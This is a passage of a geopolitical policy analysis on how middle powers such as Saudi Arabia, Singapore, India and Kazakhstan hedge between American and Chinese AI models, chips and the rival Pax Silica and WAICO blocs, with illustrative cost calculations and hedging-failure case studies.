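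### Saudi Arabia, Singapore and India

Saudi Arabia mixes the two powers' technology most openly. Aramco, the state oil company, installed DeepSeek in its main data centre in 2025. In September 2026 Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, ten months after Washington had approved its purchase of American chips. Humain also has ALLaM, an Arabic model developed in the kingdom. Its use of a Chinese model meets the stricter version of the test for hedging, because it could give American officials a reason to tighten the conditions on those chips. The Chinese model offers protection against losing American models, but if Washington cut off chip sales, Humain would have fewer and fewer chips to run it on.

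Singapore has spread its risk by building on different developers' models over time. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version from scratch in 2023. For later versions it trained open models further on regional text, starting with Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore owns the regional data and tests and can reuse them with another base model, so it could replace Qwen after some retraining, but it would still depend on another developer to publish a good base model.

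India has a disputed border with China and banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. Yet in January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, and the Indian company Krutrim offered them on its cloud. The finance ministry told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. Officials evidently worried more about where data went than about who had trained the model.

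India is also paying for models of its own. The Bengaluru company Sarvam used government-subsidised computing to train two from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and launched them in February 2026. A year earlier it had been adapting a French model. Sarvam can now produce its next version without waiting for a foreign release, an independence that Humain's platform and recent versions of SEA-LION lack. It still trains on Nvidia chips, and its models are much less capable than frontier models.

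### What a fallback is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a fallback is worth keeping. Suppose access to American models is worth V = 100 a year to a country, and its fallback would be worth F = 80 if used all year. The difference, V − F, is the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Each year, the country has a probability p = 0.2 of losing access to American models for d = 0.25 of a year. Keeping the fallback annoys Washington and raises that probability by q.

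Without a fallback, the country expects to lose pdV a year. With one, it loses only the premium during a cut-off, but cut-offs are more likely, so it expects to lose (p + q)d(V − F). The fallback pays if its yearly cost is below the difference:

pdV − (p + q)d(V − F) = pdF − qd(V − F).

| Value of fallback (F) | Added risk of cut-off (q) | Fallback pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 4 |
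| 80 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A large frontier premium makes the fallback less useful in a cut-off and increases the loss from each additional cut-off. The country therefore loses 0.5 from the same retaliation when the fallback is good and 1.5 when it is poor. Even a free fallback worth 40 would leave the country worse off than having none once q passed about 0.13. For a free fallback worth 80, the threshold is 0.8, at which point a cut-off would be certain.

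The results are sensitive to two assumptions. If cut-offs last only 18 days, as in June, the 4 in the top row falls to about 0.8. The formula also assumes that retaliation affects only access to models. If keeping a Chinese model also brought a one-in-ten chance of losing chip supplies worth 35, the expected loss would be 3.5, and the gain in the second row would disappear. So far Washington has directed its warnings at Huawei's chips much more than at foreigners who run Chinese models, and q is probably small for most states. The cost can also be small if the country uses the fallback every day for routine work.

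### Four scenarios and four strategies

The calculation holds the frontier premium fixed, but nobody knows how it will change. Winter-Levy builds four scenarios from two uncertainties, the size of the premium and the speed of progress at the frontier. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast, the premium is large, and one company or a few have systems that others cannot easily copy. The names of the other three suggest that "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small premium, "Tiered Access" combines slower progress with a large one, and "Adopt for Advantage" combines slower progress with a small one.

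Where the premium is small, hedging is easy because a downloaded model is nearly as good as the best American ones. Hedging is much harder in Chokepoint World, where Washington would have both the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy advises holding something in the supply chain that America needs. A poor fallback might still be worth having there to keep offices running, even though it would not keep the country competitive, because cut-offs would be likelier. With F = 40 and q = 0.1, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the highest worthwhile cost of a fallback from 0.5 to 3.5.

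Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the June order, says the United States has a narrow and probably closing window to shape how AI spreads. That fits a shrinking premium better than a growing one, but the claim is a premise of the paper's analysis, not a finding.

Chatham House sorts what middle powers can do into four strategies:

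- **Specialize:** become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.
- **Align:** commit to one power's technology in return for privileged access. Its example is the UAE, which matches that country's record on chips.
- **Share:** pool money, computing and bargaining power with other states, as the European Union does.
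- **Hedge:** assemble a mixed AI stack from several foreign suppliers and build national strength where independence is essential.

Hedging in this sense takes skilled staff, purchasing rules that require systems to work together, and money set aside for changing suppliers. It can also make American, Chinese and European partners all suspicious. Chatham House recommends it for countries such as Singapore and Japan. Japan is an odd choice because it is a treaty ally of the United States, and a state that has taken a side does not pass the three-part test. It relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies and adds Japanese-language models of its own, which is sensible diversification but not hedging.

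### Leicht's objection

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that seeking independence may do more harm than dependence. In his scenario, a government worried about being cut off from foreign models could back a national one. The model is worse than the American ones, so the government tells its offices to buy it and then makes foreign models harder to use. Local companies, now working with inferior tools, lose ground to foreign competitors and ask for protection as well. Each year of protection makes reopening the market more painful. The country may still grow richer, but it falls further behind and has little that the leading powers want. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and then re-entered world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. Leicht doubts that today's ageing middle powers can do that.

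He also dismisses any cheaper half-measure as "sovereignty theatre". If the frontier matters as much as he fears and Washington is as unreliable as it looked in June, a country needs its own frontier model to be really secure. He estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, including some 3 million advanced chips.

This is a good argument against protecting a national champion. It shows, for instance, what could go wrong with the binding public procurement that Brookings favours, which would guarantee customers for middle powers' own suppliers. It is a much weaker argument against keeping a fallback, because the harm in Leicht's account comes from forcing people to use the second-best system, and a hedging state does not need to do that. Aramco did not have to give up American models to install DeepSeek, and a Singaporean company can use SEA-LION for Malay and Claude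 for programming. Leicht allows in *Import Imperatives* that having a weaker model within reach is useful in case of a cut-off, and he told 80,000 Hours that a country making enough hedged bets would probably end up fine. He mainly objects to governments mistaking the fallback for a way to reach the frontier.

The objection is still partly right, because a fallback cannot protect a bank from attackers with much better AI. A hedging state therefore still has to secure access to the best models. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's direct response to Leicht, proposes that middle powers first pool their chokepoints and bargain for access together. If the coalition held, it could later build a frontier model, and if it collapsed, its members would have learned this without spending $500 billion. guywj admits that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage by itself, because Washington can retaliate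 in security, finance and trade.

The proposed members include the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Norway, Germany and Britain, but not India or any country in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. The excluded countries can offer mostly electricity, land and capital. Leicht suggests that countries trade data centres for guaranteed access to models, and reckons that a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years would interest an American developer. The UAE is building on that scale but did not get such a guarantee in its first deals. Leicht thinks it had already used most of its bargaining power to persuade Washington to allow the chips.

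## Blocs and standards: joining one side, both or neither

A government can buy chips and choose models one deal at a time without siding with either the United States or China. Since late 2025, however, both powers have been recruiting members for their own AI groups. Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of states focused on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Beijing followed in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

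### What the two groups ask and offer

Seven countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Signatories undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies and address practices such as dumping. The declaration does not name China or include a promise to stay out of other groups. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding two days after the launch.

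Members can expect joint investment projects and faster handling of their shipments, but much of this is still only planned. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund. In August it invited bids for a cargo-verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the fund Washington had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama award (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). IANS's *AI security* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, also lists a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines among its projects.

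Pax Silica membership does not guarantee access to American technology either. The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's newest models also applied to members' citizens, and it was still in force when Washington hosted a Pax Silica summit on 25 June. Singapore signed a further Pax Silica declaration on 15 November. Four days later it came under the new chip licence requirement, as did Indonesia, which had joined WAICO instead.

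Some states have signed a statement about AI without joining Pax Silica. At the June summit, 35 countries endorsed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours light regulation, joint research and private investment, and welcomes both open and closed models. Pax Silica had 24 members at that point, so at least eleven of the 35 were not members. Bahrain's ambassador signed the statement although the kingdom had not joined, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

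WAICO is the more formal of the two because it rests on an agreement that governments sign and then ratify. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), which cites a foreign ministry briefing.

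The agreement's broad aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and for members to uphold the UN Charter. The practical offers are clearer. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places, new application centres with regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI weather system for 30 countries. These would be more useful to Laos than to the UAE, which already has engineers and wants chips.

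### How a standard creates dependence

WAICO's founders also hope to influence technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or show that a product is safe. Suppose a health ministry requires every diagnostic AI system to store its results in a format that Chinese companies largely designed. Chinese products already use the format, so they win the early contracts. Hospitals then accumulate years of records in it, and technicians and testing laboratories learn to work with it. Suppliers from other countries have to adapt their products, and may have to pay royalties if a Chinese company holds a patent on something the format requires. The format's designers will usually have the most say over its next version, although nobody can switch the format off.

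So far, most formal AI standards have come from older bodies in which Americans and Chinese both take part. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the IEEE, an engineers' association, write others. Companies also create standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, spread widely because anyone, including Chinese developers, may use it.

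These standards are often voluntary, but they can become part of national law. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

WAICO does not appear to have issued any standards, and in November the Chinese foreign ministry was still promising to get the organisation running. For now, a hedging state loses little by joining and gains an early say in any standards WAICO writes. But if the two blocs adopted conflicting standards and required members to use them in public purchasing, a state in both might need two sets of systems.

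A complete split is unlikely. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) argues that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for the split to be complete. The Chinese models running on Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia support this view.

### Who has joined what

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Founding member, July 2026 |
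| Indonesia | Not a known member | Founding member, July 2026 |
| Singapore | Founding member, December 2025 | Considering it |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Not a known member |
| UAE | Joined January 2026 | Not a known member |
| Saudi Arabia | In first talks in January 2026; apparently still outside in June | Unclear |
| Malaysia and Vietnam | Apparently outside in June 2026 | Unclear |

Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, in mid-August, it was the only country known to have done so. It has good reasons to want both. Fortune reports that the government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", and that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, by local officials' count. Kazakhstan also has minerals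 that chipmakers need. Joining the second group put some of its American business at risk, so it meets the stricter standard for an offset better than most hedgers do, but its fallback for chips is weaker.

Indonesia says it wants to benefit from both sides, although it has joined only the Chinese one. Singapore has joined only the American side but has left open the possibility of joining WAICO as well. If it did, Washington would have to decide how to treat one of Pax Silica's founders, which would be harder than disciplining a newcomer.

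The UAE's membership fits its choice of American chips. Gulf News' *Major move* reported that Helberg held a first round of talks with Saudi Arabia in January, the month the UAE joined. But Saudi Arabia is not among the 21 of the 24 members that The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named in June, and Middle East AI News mentioned only Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE as Gulf signatories of the wider statement. Malaysia and Vietnam are also missing from The National's list. Staying out has probably harmed them little so far. Malaysia's immediate problem is getting chip licences, and Singapore still needs them despite being a member.

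Joining a bloc can also provoke opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Kuik's emphasis on domestic legitimacy is relevant because a government that joins a bloc for security may lose support over land.

### India

India joined Pax Silica after its founding, signing the declaration on 20 February 2026, the last day of an international AI summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, thought the decision foreseeable but surprisingly quick. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called it another sign that India and the United States were resetting relations after a turbulent year. In August 2025 Washington had raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly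 to punish India for buying Russian oil.

The political scientists Zaki Laïdi and Yves Tiberghien nevertheless regard India as the leading hedger. The term they use, "hedging power", suggests that a state can gain influence from being courted by several powers. India's memberships make their view of the country plausible. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where China is a leading member. It buys weapons from Russia, France and the United States. Few countries have a market large enough for so many governments to tolerate their ties to rival powers.

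Days after the 50% tariffs took effect in 2025, Narendra Modi went to China for the first time in seven years and met Xi. In February 2026 Donald Trump announced a trade deal with much lower tariffs, and India joined Pax Silica the same month. The visit may have reminded Washington that it could lose India, in which case hedging gave India leverage. But Trump also said that Modi had agreed to stop buying Russian oil, so India may have won the lower tariffs through that concession.

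The main argument against calling India a hedger is its rivalry with China. A border clash in 2020 killed at least 20 Indian soldiers and prompted the ban on Chinese apps. India had already tightened its rules on Chinese investment that April. China is also the closest partner of Pakistan, which is India's other main adversary and a founding member of WAICO. India can improve relations with Beijing, but it could hardly rely on Beijing for its security or its AI. Washington knows this, which makes any Indian threat to switch sides less believable. Much of India's well-known balancing is between the United States and Russia, and Russia cannot supply advanced AI.

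Of the three parts of the test, India does worst on avoiding sides. It has joined the American bloc but, as far as anyone has reported, not the Chinese one. It also signed November's San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration covers protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, and the signatories plan five working groups. But it creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so signing it falls well short of an alliance.

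India does have offsetting policies. It has hosted DeepSeek's models and stayed active in BRICS while deepening its technology ties with Washington. But hosting a model puts little at risk. India's best fallback is domestic models such as Sarvam's, and even those depend on Nvidia chips.

India is therefore a leading hedger in its foreign policy overall but a poor example of hedging between American and Chinese AI. It leans towards Washington and guards against Washington's unreliability, mainly by building its own technology. That could change if the border dispute with China eased, which would make Chinese suppliers more acceptable, or if Washington imposed another round of punitive tariffs, which would make American suppliers less acceptable.

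### Washington's demand for a choice

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed officials in Washington. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI statement. According to Stanciuc, the draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a subscription. The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change, and the department refused to discuss what it called purportedly leaked documents.

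The draft's requests went beyond what the signatories had agreed to. Neither text forbids joining another group. Some of the intended recipients, such as Bahrain, were not members of Pax Silica.

By October the State Department was making the same demand in public. Fortune quotes it as saying that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". The word "substantively" leaves room for compromise, since a government might keep its seat in WAICO but send a junior official to meetings and adopt none of its standards.

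Beijing has presented itself as the less demanding partner. The Chinese embassy in Washington answered that the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and that major countries should not own AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reported that in July China had submitted a paper to the United Nations asserting every state's right to choose its own path in digital technology. This position suits hedging states but also Beijing, which gains more than Washington does when American partners join both groups. China has been less relaxed in other disputes, and used its control of critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war.

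Washington does not appear to have punished any country for belonging to both groups. In late October Fortune still described Kazakhstan as a member of both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other members, including Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence proves little.

Even an unenforced threat can deter a cautious government. Suppose a state would gain 1 from joining WAICO and lose 10 if Washington retaliated. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If a warning raises the perceived chance from 5% to 20%, the expected result goes from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 1. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why Singapore might wait to see what happens to Kazakhstan. They also show why token participation is attractive, since it lowers the chance of retaliation while keeping a say in WAICO's standards.

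### Will hedging fail?

Korolev's model of failed hedging can be used to judge how long hedging can last. In this model, a state can hedge only while there is some doubt about which great power will prevail in its region (structural uncertainty). It also needs protection it can call on if one power turns against it (protective options), and leaders prudent enough to recognise how far they can go before a great power reacts.

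Korolev treats Georgia as a case of failed hedging. Under Mikheil Saakashvili, it moved towards NATO despite sharing a border with Russia. In April 2008 NATO promised that Georgia would one day become a member, but gave no date and no protection in the meantime. That August Saakashvili ordered an attack on the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia invaded. Saakashvili had taken a risk that only real protection could have justified, when Georgia had only a distant promise of membership.

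Ukraine, the other failure, resembles the dispute over dual membership more closely. For years it kept close economic ties with both Russia and the European Union. By 2013 it had to choose between Russia's customs union and the EU's proposed free-trade deal, because members of the customs union had to apply a common external tariff. President Viktor Yanukovych dropped the EU deal under Russian pressure, mass protests drove him from power, and Russia seized Crimea. In 1994 Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances that did not commit any country to fight for it.

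Malaysia and Vietnam have done better. Neither the United States nor China fully dominates Southeast Asia, and Malaysia and Vietnam have other partners, such as Japan. Their leaders have also been careful. Vietnam, for example, has pledged to host no foreign bases.

Korolev's conditions suggest that hedging on chips will fail. There is little doubt that the United States leads, Huawei offers little protection, and a prudent government will often give way to Washington, as the UAE did. Hedging is easier to sustain with downloaded models, and membership of both blocs falls somewhere in between. The two blocs are legally compatible, unlike Ukraine's two trade deals, so whether a state can stay in both depends on how much pressure Washington is willing to apply.

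Some of the hedging model does not apply to AI. Georgia and Ukraine had a hostile neighbour that could invade, whereas a middle power that mishandles its AI policy is more likely to lose a licence or access to an AI model. That can be very damaging, but a later government may be able to reverse it. Hedging can also fail on chips while it continues on AI models, and an invasion has no real equivalent to this partial failure. The protective options differ too, since ASEAN may help Vietnam withstand diplomatic pressure but cannot supply it with processors.

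### How much leverage middle powers have

Gideon Rachman, the chief foreign affairs columnist of the *Financial Times*, is sceptical about middle powers, and the record on AI partly supports his view. Middle powers compete with one another for chips and investment, and their quarrels with neighbours often matter more than their shared interest in independence. India and Indonesia might both like to avoid choosing between the United States and China, but India would not trust a Chinese-led body to provide the alternative. Raw materials are not a sure source of strength either, because the greatest profits in AI come from designing chips and models.

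Kyle Chan of Brookings is more optimistic about individual states. Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, and in Chan's view this gives power to "swing countries". Kazakhstan is the best example so far. If Washington expelled it, China would have a better chance of securing its minerals, which is probably one reason the warnings have not yet led to punishment. But a state has this leverage only while both powers want what it has and believe it might go to the other. The UAE has less now than when G42 still used Huawei's equipment, and India has less than its size would suggest.

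Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues for collective action to prevent the great powers from playing smaller states off against each other. But a coalition that pools money and computing has to agree on who pays and who hosts the machines, which is difficult. A joint refusal to choose a side would require much less. Washington could expel Kazakhstan with little harm to the rest of Pax Silica, but it would be more reluctant to expel members if Singapore, India and the UAE said that they, too, reserved the right to join WAICO. None of them has publicly done so, and the UAE, whose exemption for G42 comes up for renewal in April 2027, has the most to lose by going first.
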